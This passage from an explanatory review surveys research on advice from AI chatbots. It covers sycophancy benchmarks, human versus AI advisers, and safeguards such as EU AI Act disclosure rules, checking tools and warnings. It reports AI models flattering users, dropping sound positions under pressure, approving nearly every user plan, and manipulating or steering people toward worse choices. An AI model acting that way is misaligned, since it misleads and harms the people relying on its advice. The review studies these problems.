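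The combined rates are harder to interpret than the double acquittals. A reply that says jealousy is natural counts as validation, but it may also be a decent way to start telling someone they behaved badly. Klem and Peters acknowledge that some of what they counted may be ordinary politeness or empathy.

Models also differ a good deal in how much they validate users in disputes. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranked ten models on this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest. Many of the models validated users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work.

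*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models in ten-message conversations. Another model played a user who kept pressing for agreement, for example by demanding that the chatbot take their side against a colleague. Grok 4.6 gave in or flattered too much in 26.2 per cent of the 390 conversations designed to test this, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4 per cent. Five of the eight models did so in roughly half of these conversations or more.

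These figures do not measure how often ordinary users meet flattery. The researchers made the test harder by writing two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, keeping that one. A single misplaced sentence could also count as a failure, and only about a third of the failures were severe. But in 94 per cent of the failures, the problem appeared after the model's first reply, so a one-question test would have missed it. The most common failure was to abandon a sound position when the user insisted but offered no new evidence.

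In the letter to *Science*, Meng had warned that less sycophancy might mean less empathy, and Pulipaka and colleagues found some support for this. When they instructed the models to put accuracy first, failures through flattery fell to 3.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Gemini then ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings in 41.8 per cent of the 110 conversations designed to test empathy, up from 5.5 per cent.

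Under a third set of instructions, which called for both honesty and warmth, flattery fell by about half or more in all four models tested, and none became colder. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is hurt and also tell them that they owe an apology. The researchers had tuned the instructions to their own scoring rules, so other tests might show a smaller drop in flattery.

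## Human and AI advisers compared

Many people say they would rather take advice from a person than from a machine. In the die-roll experiments, such preferences did not appear to affect behaviour, since human and AI advice to lie worked about equally well. But those experiments used only one task and short written texts. Other studies comparing humans and AI have had mixed results. They covered advice on investments, everyday dilemmas and donations, as well as unethical instructions from supervisors.

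### Advice on investments

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's in London, ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people and published them in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then looked at an investment, decided provisionally how much to put in, and received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser. Afterwards they could change the amount. They could win or lose real money.

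In all three experiments, AI advice changed people's decisions about as much as human advice did. An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), reports figures for two experiments, probably two of these three. In the first, 138 people made 32 investments each, and in the second, 578 people made 26 each. The average weight on advice was 0.43, so someone who planned to invest £100 and was advised to invest £200 would typically invest about £143. This weight is within the range of averages that Bailey and colleagues found in earlier research on advice.

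The contrast between participants' preferences and their behaviour is less striking in these figures than it sounds. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), and the average was 57. Someone with such a slight preference for human advice has little reason to ignore a sensible suggestion from a machine.

People with strong preferences followed their preferred adviser more. The poster still concludes that "preferences barely matter", and a later abstract of *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* suggests that preferences and the use of advice are independent. The abstract goes too far, since a strong preference seems to make some difference, though it would hardly affect the average if few people had one. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers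 did, perhaps because someone can prefer a human and still intend to listen to an AI.

In one of the three experiments, Antipov reports that people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but were no less influenced by AI advice. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with a particular recommendation. For example, someone may resent AI for threatening jobs and still agree with its advice that an investment is too risky.

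Attitudes to AI do seem to matter in some other tasks. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance from either an AI or a human. Those who felt more positive about AI did worse, but only when their guidance came from an AI. Advice about a face may be harder to judge on its merits than advice about an investment, so general attitudes may have more influence. This finding doesn't directly contradict the investment results, because the face experiment measured accuracy rather than how far people moved towards the advice.

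People may also judge a particular adviser instead of AI in general. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people use advice more when they think the adviser, human or AI, is an expert. In a retirement investment task, their opinion of the firm that provided the AI also mattered. A bank's customers might therefore distrust AI in general but follow the bank's chatbot because they trust the bank.

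Musso and Kappes did not test whether the advice was good. Their results suggest that disliking AI does little to protect people from bad financial advice from it, but also that people who can't afford a human adviser might benefit from AI advice even if they would prefer a person.

### Other comparisons with money at stake

Unlike some other investment studies, Roberts's found a difference between human and AI advisers. In an experiment with 384 people at the London School of Economics, participants gave more weight to investment advice they believed came from a human, but only when it was advice to invest less than they had planned. Perhaps people take a warning more seriously from someone who could lose money too. But Roberts had not predicted this pattern, and some differences will appear by chance when researchers split their results into subgroups. Neither the amount at stake nor whether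 people were deciding for themselves or for someone else had a detectable effect on the weight they gave to AI advice.

*Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) also reports that investors prefer human expertise, in this case for stock market predictions. By contrast, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026) found no reliable difference in how often people in a trust game took advice from ChatGPT and from another participant. Time pressure made no reliable difference either.

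*Robo-investment aversion* examines whether people are more reluctant to let an algorithm handle morally controversial investments. In its fourth experiment, a forecasting task, people showed no general aversion to algorithms, but how much they used human advice depended on whether the investment was controversial. The researchers think the results may have differed from those of their first three experiments because those asked about the morality of investment decisions, while the fourth was about who could forecast better. Many people may believe an algorithm forecasts better but still not want it to decide whether to profit from something controversial.

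These studies do not show that people generally follow human advice more than AI advice. In the investment game by Musso and Kappes, participants received dozens of recommendations, which may have led them to pay more attention to the advice and less to its source. If so, a preference for human advice would be clearest when people receive a single recommendation and have little other information.

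### Trust in moral advisers

*People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) describes research in which people preferred human moral advisers to AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. Their concerns included AI's lack of human experience.

In Landes and colleagues' first experiment on everyday dilemmas, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, but advice from both influenced their answers equally. Researchers who asked only about trust would therefore have overestimated the influence of human advice.

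How people judge an AI also depends on its role. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked people to evaluate AI systems that check whether others follow existing rules, such as a ban on forced labour in a supply chain. Across five studies, people rated AI more highly than humans in this role because they thought it less likely to have ulterior motives.

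These ratings don't show that an AI would be well suited to urging people to be honest, because they came from consumers, not from people the AI was telling to give up money. In the die-roll experiments, advice to be honest did not detectably reduce lying, whether it came from an AI or a human.

### A live conversation about a donation

Maier and colleagues let people discuss a real decision with an adviser instead of only reading advice. Each participant entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some first talked to another participant, and some decided without advice.

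Of the 572 people in the final sample, 149 were human advisers and the other 423 decided about a donation. The researchers explained the lottery to the human and AI advisers in similar words and did not ask either to argue for giving or for keeping the money.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
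| Rated rationality (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | |
| Average words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | |
| Adviser approved of the person's plan | 87% | 47% | |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | |

Participants thought much more highly of the AI than of the human adviser, and they rated its advice as more convincing and of better quality. But the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance, and people were about equally confident in their decisions whether they had the AI adviser, the human adviser or no adviser.

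Landes and colleagues found the opposite in their ratings, with participants trusting humans more. A likely reason is that Maier and colleagues' participants were rating a conversation they had just had. The human advisers were members of the public who knew little about the charity and wrote about 65 words in five minutes. The AI wrote eight times as much in four minutes, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. The results might have been different with professional advisers.

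Only 64 per cent of participants who talked to a person believed that they had, even though the researchers had promised that there was no deception. Everyone who talked to the AI knew it was an AI. When the researchers excluded participants who did not believe their human adviser was human, donations still did not differ reliably between the human and AI groups, and most of the differences in ratings remained.

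### How to read the null result

A null result means that an experiment did not detect a difference. This is not the same as evidence that there is none, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. It helps to check which effects the data rule out.

People who talked to the AI gave £4.6 less on average than people who had no adviser. The reported averages and test statistic imply a 95 per cent interval for this difference of about £10 less to £1 more. This is fairly good evidence that talking to the AI did not make people much more generous, but it doesn't rule out that it reduced donations by as much as a third. For people advised by the AI compared with those advised by a human, the interval is about £8 less to £3 more.

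Maier and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. Here, one hypothesis is that two groups would give the same amount on average, and the other is that they would give different amounts. The Bayes factor is

probability of the data if there is no difference ÷ probability of the data if there is a difference.

The Bayes factor for AI advice compared with no advice was 2.37, which means the data were 2.37 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. This is weak evidence for no difference, since a factor of 1 would favour neither hypothesis. Someone who considered the two hypotheses equally likely before the experiment should now put the probability of no difference at 2.37/3.37, or about 70 per cent.

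| Comparison | Bayes factor for no difference | Probability of no difference, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser and no adviser | 2.37 | 70% |
| AI adviser and human adviser | 5.21 | 84% |
| Human adviser and no adviser | 5.92 | 86% |

Even these probabilities may be too high, because they depend on how large the researchers assumed any difference would be. Maier and colleagues used a standard assumption that, if there is a difference, it has an even chance of exceeding about 0.7 standard deviations. In this experiment that is about £17, more than half of what people gave without advice. Few people would expect a four-minute chat to have such a large effect. The Bayes factors are therefore evidence mainly against large effects, and a difference of £3 or £4 remains quite possible.

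The die-roll experiment, with Bayes factors of at least ten, provides stronger evidence than the donation experiment that human and AI advisers are equally influential. It also found that advice to lie had a clear effect whether it came from a human or an AI, whereas neither adviser had a detectable effect in the donation experiment.

The averages could also hide changes in individual donations, so participants with an adviser were asked before the conversation how much they planned to give. Most stayed close to their plan, and the planned amount accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in final donations. Five of these 294 participants changed their donation by more than £50, and four of the five gave less than planned.

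Asking for a plan may have limited the effect of the advice. People who had just typed in £30 may have felt committed to it, even though the researchers told them it wasn't binding. The group without an adviser did not state a plan first, so it differed from the other two groups in more than the lack of advice. A better comparison group would have stated a plan, done something else for four minutes and then made a final decision.

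The lottery may also have affected the results. Most participants could expect not to win, so a promise to give £30 cost them much less than £30 on average. People may not think hard about how to divide money they will probably never receive, and they may not change their minds about it either.

### An adviser that adapts to the user

When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to GPT-5.5 without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, whether they asked it to decide as a participant or as an adviser. But in the conversations where it suggested an amount to a participant, it suggested only about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did.

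Maier and colleagues think the model adapted its suggestions to each person. If someone said they were thinking of giving £30, it might call that generous or say that £40 would also be reasonable. This would help explain why so little changed, because people can't move towards a recommendation that matches what they already planned. The model approved of the user's plan, openly or by building on it, in 87 per cent of conversations, and it almost never challenged a plan.

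This is a plausible explanation, though the experiment doesn't establish it. Both kinds of adviser had read an example in which someone gives £47 and keeps £50, which may have drawn their suggestions towards the middle. The model suggested an amount in only about two-thirds of its conversations, and those conversations may not have been typical. The average suggestion was also higher than what people gave without advice, so donations should have gone up if people had simply followed the suggestions.

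Human advisers approved much less often than AI advisers, in 47 per cent of conversations. People who talked to them didn't detectably change their donations either, so agreement can't be the whole explanation. The human advisers often said very little, and two-thirds of them never suggested an amount.

However, the gap in approval is useful evidence on sycophancy because it doesn't rely on a comparison with Reddit users. Maier and colleagues compared an AI with ordinary people in the same kind of live conversation and found that the AI approved far more often. The AI's 87 per cent approval rate includes replies that only implied approval, so it doesn't mean that the model openly praised nearly everyone.

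Participants noticed that the AI agreed with them more than the human advisers did. Whether the adviser was human or AI, people who thought it had agreed with them were less likely to think it had tried to manipulate them. An adviser trying to mislead someone could take advantage of this by first agreeing with their plan.

The difference between £97 and £37 also matters for testing AI systems. In conversation, the model's advice was close to what an ordinary person would say, but a researcher who only asked the model what it would do might conclude that it would urge everyone to give everything away.

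### When AI has more influence

An AI adviser can influence people more than a human adviser when both are trying to persuade. Greubel and colleagues ran an experiment in which 3,700 participants chose between a better and a worse index fund, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that the share of people who chose the better fund fell from 64 to 34 per cent when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers had less influence on people's choices.

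Chatbots' advantage over humans in the political experiments most likely came from how much relevant argument they can write, not from people preferring to listen to machines. A chatbot can produce several paragraphs while a person is still typing a sentence. The chatbots became less persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues made them write short messages at human typing speed. The AI in the die-roll experiment had no such advantage, because Leib and colleagues had matched its texts to the human ones.

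The donation experiment shows that writing more isn't enough to persuade people. GPT-5.5 wrote far more than the human advisers but had no instructions to change anyone's mind. In Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment, the AI that raised donations was arguing for donating.

People can also defer to machines with little claim to expertise. Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* describes two experiments in which random advice from robots swayed people's judgement, even though the researchers had told participants that the AI had limited capabilities and could be wrong. Lead researcher Colin Holbrook called for "healthy skepticism about AI", especially in life-or-death decisions. These results show that such a warning doesn't stop people from deferring to robots. They don't show whether people defer more to robots than to humans, which would require a comparison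 with human advisers who give equally random advice.

### When humans have more influence

In *Chatbot or humanaut?*, Babin and Chauhan (2026) studied how advice affects behaviour in economic games, where people's choices determine how much money they and others receive. According to Maier and colleagues, people preferred human advice, and it led to more generous or cooperative behaviour than AI advice did.

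Perhaps people care more about what a human adviser thinks of them. Someone who keeps all the money after another person has urged them to share may feel they have let that person down, but few people would worry about disappointing a chatbot. If this is right, human advisers should have an advantage mainly when they advise people to give something up. Someone who already wants the money doesn't need social pressure to follow advice to lie for it, which could be why the source of the advice made no difference to the die rolls people reported.

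The donation experiment neither confirms nor refutes this. Its human advisers could have exerted some social pressure, and people who talked to them gave £2.5 more than those who talked to the AI. But that difference could easily be due to chance, and the advisers had not been asked to recommend generosity.

People also seem more willing to follow unethical instructions from a human than from an AI, as Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) found when they compared human and AI supervisors. This seems to conflict with the die-roll result, where AI advice to break a rule worked as well as human advice.

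Instructions differ from advice, though, because people are free to ignore an adviser, while a supervisor expects obedience and may be able to punish refusal or reward compliance. Employees may doubt that an AI supervisor has real authority, or expect a human manager to overrule it if they complain. They may also think that "my manager told me to" is a better defence than "the software told me to". In an experiment on advice, however, people judged selfish choices about equally leniently whether an AI or a human had recommended them.

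The person's own interests may differ too. Following advice to over-report a die roll earns people money, whereas an unethical instruction at work may mainly benefit the employer while the employee takes the risk. People looking for an excuse to do what they already want may accept one from any source, but people have less reason to obey when they gain nothing.

### What the experiments have in common

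The main comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Form of the advice | Which adviser had more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Leib and colleagues, die rolls | Short text recommending a profitable lie | About equal |
| Musso and Kappes, investments | Recommended amount | About equal |
| Landes and colleagues, everyday dilemmas | One paragraph | About equal |
| Maier and colleagues, donations | Live conversation with no set goal | No detectable effect of either |
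| Greubel and colleagues, index funds | Live conversation promoting one fund | AI |
| Babin and Chauhan, economic games | Advice on how to treat others | Human |
| Lanz and colleagues, supervisors | Unethical instruction | Human |

When a human and an AI give much the same advice, people usually follow it to a similar extent. The exceptions on investments, such as the one Roberts found, are too few and inconsistent to change this conclusion. An AI has more influence than a human when it can use its speed and knowledge to argue in conversation, while a human probably has more when the person being advised cares about the adviser's approval or authority.

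This explanation fits the results but was devised after they were known, and the experiments also differ in their participants, AI systems and dates. For example, the donation and fund experiments differ both in whether the adviser tried to persuade and in whether the choice had a correct answer. To separate these influences, researchers could give the same human and AI advisers two tasks, one in which following the advice earns people money and one in which it costs them money. In each task, half the advisers would try to persuade and the other half would only discuss the decision.

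Some workplace chatbots could combine the advantages of human and AI advisers. A salesperson's chatbot might generate long arguments for misleading a customer, and the salesperson might also assume that the manager who installed it endorses its advice. The resistance that Lanz and colleagues found could then be weaker, because the salesperson would associate the advice with a human authority.

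## Disclosure, checking tools and other safeguards

Safeguards can change the advice an AI gives, how people read it, or how easily they can act on it. For example, if employees might ask the company's chatbot whether to add an invented taxi fare to an expense claim, the company could train the chatbot to advise against it, show warnings that help employees judge the advice, or ask for receipts. One safeguard is compulsory in the European Union, where companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine.

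### The duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that a later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed only parts of Article 50. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

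The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the notice is meant to help people make informed decisions and avoid relying too much on AI. One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders where people are more easily misled, for example when they seek financial, legal or health advice. It also wants to avoid "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see too often.

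Several kinds of AI influence fall outside this duty. Companies don't have to tell people they are dealing with AI when that is obvious. One of the Commission's examples is an internal assistant for trained staff who know what it is, so a chatbot used by a salesperson could qualify. The rule also doesn't require companies to tell customers that a human agent is getting help from an AI system, because the customer isn't talking to the AI directly. The Commission also excludes text auto-completion, although slanted suggestions from writing assistants have changed people's opinions.

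### Why a label may change nothing

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels like those called for by the AI Act and two US bills introduced in 2023. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

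About 95 per cent of people who saw the AI label believed it, whereas 31 per cent of those who saw no label thought that AI had written the message. But the label made no detectable difference to how far people's opinions moved, how accurate they considered the message or whether they would share it. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100. The 95 per cent interval for the label's effect, compared with no label, ran from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more, so a label might remove up to about 18 per cent of the messages' effect. In the die-roll experiment, a reduction of roughly 40 per cent remained possible.

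The label in this study called the AI an expert, which a legal notice doesn't have to do, and a plainer label might have made readers more doubtful. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages. Older participants did respond about three points less to a message labelled as AI-written than to one labelled as human-written, but age was the only one of five personal characteristics that made a difference.

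A label that identifies the adviser as an AI doesn't show whether the advice is good. People who find the advice convincing, or welcome it as an excuse to lie, have little reason to reject it when they learn that a machine wrote it. Most people who open a chatbot also already know they are talking to an AI. Everyone in the UK trial of personal advice knew this, and most still said they had followed the advice.

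It is unclear whether telling people what the adviser stands to gain would help more. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which an AI system promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one in four people noticed the promotion, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce its effect.

Disclosure can still serve other aims on the Commission's list, such as preventing impersonation and fraud. If a caller uses a synthetic voice to pose as someone's grandson and ask for money, a notice would expose the deception because it is about who is speaking. People may also want to know they are talking to a machine before they confide in it or grow attached to it. These are good reasons for a disclosure rule even if it does nothing to stop people from following bad advice.

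### A button for checking claims

A checking tool gives people information about the claim instead of the speaker. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested one with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a list, and the assistant replied with misinformation. McVerry (2026), in the Penn State news report *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, writes that one false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

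The assistant was either more or less conversational. It also came in four versions: one with no checking tool, one with a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and two with a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. In one of the button versions, people had to press it before continuing, and in the other they could ignore it.

People found the false claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational. According to Liao and Sundar, this is because a chatty style makes people less likely to apply the common assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check, and they were also less likely to accept false claims as accurate. When checking was optional, nearly half of participants did it. McVerry reports the direction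 of these effects but not their size.

People who chose to press the optional button may already have been more suspicious, so their lower trust doesn't show that the tool caused it. The compulsory button is a better test, because both trusting and suspicious people had to press it. Each participant asked only one question, and someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day would probably check far fewer than half of the answers.

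Because every answer was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the tool helps people tell true claims from false ones. The tool may do so if it confirms true answers as reliably as it exposes false ones. The experiment also measured people's judgements about the information, not their decisions about treatment.

Fact-checking would do little against much of the advice to lie about die rolls. Participants read in one text that no one would know and that they would get a higher reward. Both statements were true, so a fact-checking tool would have supported the advice. To expose bad moral advice, a tool would have to evaluate the recommendation itself, which is harder to do by searching for evidence.

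### Warnings during a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested how a warning system affected the choices people made while talking to an AI. They asked 150 people in the United States to use GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation about social media. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to use a manipulative tactic in ten of its 28 replies. In each of these, it flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human experiences, raised a topic the user hadn't asked about, or made a harmful suggestion. One harmful suggestion for the presentation was to share internal messages and clients' names.

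In two of the five groups, a second AI system monitored the conversation. When it detected one of these tactics, it showed the user an animated barking dog and a prompt to reconsider. One group could dismiss the prompt, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of them also practised writing a manipulative message.

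| Safeguard | Choices that followed the AI's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference. The 95 per cent interval for its effect, calculated from the reported averages and their spread, is roughly 8 to 28 points. In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than another nearby. Half of the people without a safeguard chose the praised hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who received dismissable warnings.

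With only 30 people in each group, the results for the other safeguards are inconclusive. Both briefings reduced compliance by about 12 points, which could be a real benefit. The researchers expected the compulsory reply to work best. It seemed to do worse than the dismissable warning, but the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps people who had to write a reply every time focused on getting past that step.

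The researchers' main planned measure was whether people noticed the manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80 per cent never flagged a scripted one, and no safeguard reliably increased flagging. Afterwards, people who had seen warnings did not report more manipulation either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. But flagging takes effort, and someone who has just seen a dog bark at a message may see no point in reporting it.

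### Good advice that people reject

People shown dismissable warnings received about 13 each, including about four on replies with no scripted manipulation. Most of those four were probably false alarms, because when the two lead researchers checked a sample of such replies without knowing the script, each found manipulation in only 2 per cent. Outside an experiment, people who saw a warning after almost every second reply might soon ignore them all.

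A lower rate of compliance isn't always an improvement. The chatbot flattered users before making a suggestion, and the researchers counted accepting the suggestion as giving in to manipulation, even though it could have been a good one. The hotel choice is better evidence of a benefit, because people could check that the favoured hotel was worse value.

The harm from rejecting good advice can easily exceed the benefit from rejecting bad advice. Suppose a chatbot disagrees with people 100 times and is right 80 times. At first they accept its answer 60 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. A safeguard then makes them more sceptical of all its answers, and they accept only 30 per cent. They avoid 20 × 0.3 = 6 mistakes but reject 80 × 0.3 = 24 more right answers. The safeguard would be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting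 a right one.

This might hold for advice to commit fraud but seldom does for advice about hotels, so safeguards need testing with both good and bad advice. Warnings could also be limited to subjects where mistakes are serious, much as the Commission recommends for disclosure reminders.

### Answering before the AI does

Another way to slow people down is to ask for their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before accepting the AI's answer. In earlier research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, these measures reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, at least in single decisions. But in a study where 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three forcing measures failed, especially among participants who were less inclined to think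 effortfully.

People may also dislike these measures. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which asking people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance. The most effective measures were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome, which gives companies a reason to leave them out.

Answering first protects people less when the AI can argue. In the study by Jones and colleagues, many students felt very sure of a correct answer but gave it up after a conversation with the chatbot.

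Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice might work better against advice to lie. Die-roll researchers avoid doing this because it would force people to lie openly, but that is an advantage in a safeguard. An expenses system could ask employees how much they spent and record the amount before its assistant suggested anything. Employees could still raise the figure later, but they would find it harder to see this as anything but cheating. It is unclear whether this would reduce dishonesty, because the experiments that asked for an answer first studied people's mistakes rather than their temptation to lie.

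### Opposing arguments and less approval

Developers can try to make advice less one-sided instead of interrupting the people who read it. The chatbot tested by Conlon and Schwardmann did more to bring people with opposite leanings together when it gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts. The effect had no clear relation to how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked. This suggests that useful information matters more than prompting people to reflect. But the researchers did not assign the arguments, facts or questions at random, so other differences between the conversations could explain the pattern.

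They also found no evidence that flattery made criticism easier to accept, so developers can't assume that a chatbot must praise users before telling them something unwelcome.

Presenting more opposing arguments is not always better. *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people with varying levels of conspiracy belief responded to a chatbot that set mainstream and alternative views side by side. People across that range found it balanced, including those who distrust mainstream media. But one of the researchers said in PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints* that on climate change this approach risks "creating a false equivalence". A chatbot that gave equal space to arguments for and against falsifying an expense claim would have a similar problem, and might even give the employee an excuse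 they hadn't thought of.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that training can make models approve of users less often. The live experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives some reason to expect that this would make users more willing to make amends, but its disapproving chatbot was instructed to disapprove of everyone. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained to approve only when users deserve it leads people to apologise when they should, without leading blameless people to apologise too.

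A second adviser could also offer disagreement, but a second chatbot may not offer much, because all the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's leaning. If two chatbots agree with the user, a bad decision could look independently confirmed. A colleague, or a chatbot instructed to find objections, would probably be more useful.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act also restricts the advice itself. Article 5(1)(a) bans some manipulative AI practices if they meet four conditions, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out:

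- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

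Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission notes that a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from people giving them good ratings during training. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban would cover this chatbot if some users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack. The ban would not apply if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

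A company also cannot escape the ban just by telling people that they are talking to AI. The Commission accepts in a footnote that deceptive techniques may sometimes still distort people's behaviour significantly despite such notices. This fits the experiments in which labels did not change how much people were persuaded.

Most of the advice in the experiments would probably remain legal. The Commission interprets the ban narrowly and excludes lawful persuasion from it. Advice to over-report a die roll costs the researchers a few pounds at most, which is hardly significant harm. A chatbot that approves of a user's behaviour after a quarrel may damage a friendship, but it would be hard to prove that it had impaired the user's ability to decide.

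Openly unethical advice may also fall outside the ban in Article 5. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a salesperson that lying about an investment would raise their commission and that customers are unlikely to notice. Harm to the customers counts under Article 5, and it could be serious. But the chatbot may not have deceived or manipulated the salesperson, who understands what it is recommending. The ban mainly protects people's ability to make informed decisions, and the salesperson's decision to lie could be an informed one. Other laws, such as those against fraud, would still apply to the sale.

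### Making the act harder

When people already know that an act is wrong, making it harder to hide may be more effective. In the delegation experiments, nearly everyone who reported their own die rolls told the truth, perhaps because they suspected that the researchers could also see the rolls. Nobody had advised them to lie, so the result doesn't show that the risk of being caught would cancel out such advice. But that risk would at least undermine the promise that nobody will know, which many of the texts relied on.

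When an AI system carries out the act, its operator can instruct it not to cheat in a specific way, though this did not stop every model that researchers tested. When people act for themselves, the form they fill in could display the same rule, or a reminder that they are responsible for what they enter. The reminder may not add much, because participants in the die-roll experiment already held themselves mostly responsible for their reports, and many still lied.

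Requiring receipts does not rely on employees to recognise or resist bad advice, so it also works against persuasive or untested chatbots. It takes honest employees some time, and a determined cheat can forge a receipt. Many private decisions cannot be checked this way. After a quarrel, for example, no record shows who ought to apologise, so a safeguard would have to improve the chatbot's advice or the user's judgement of it.
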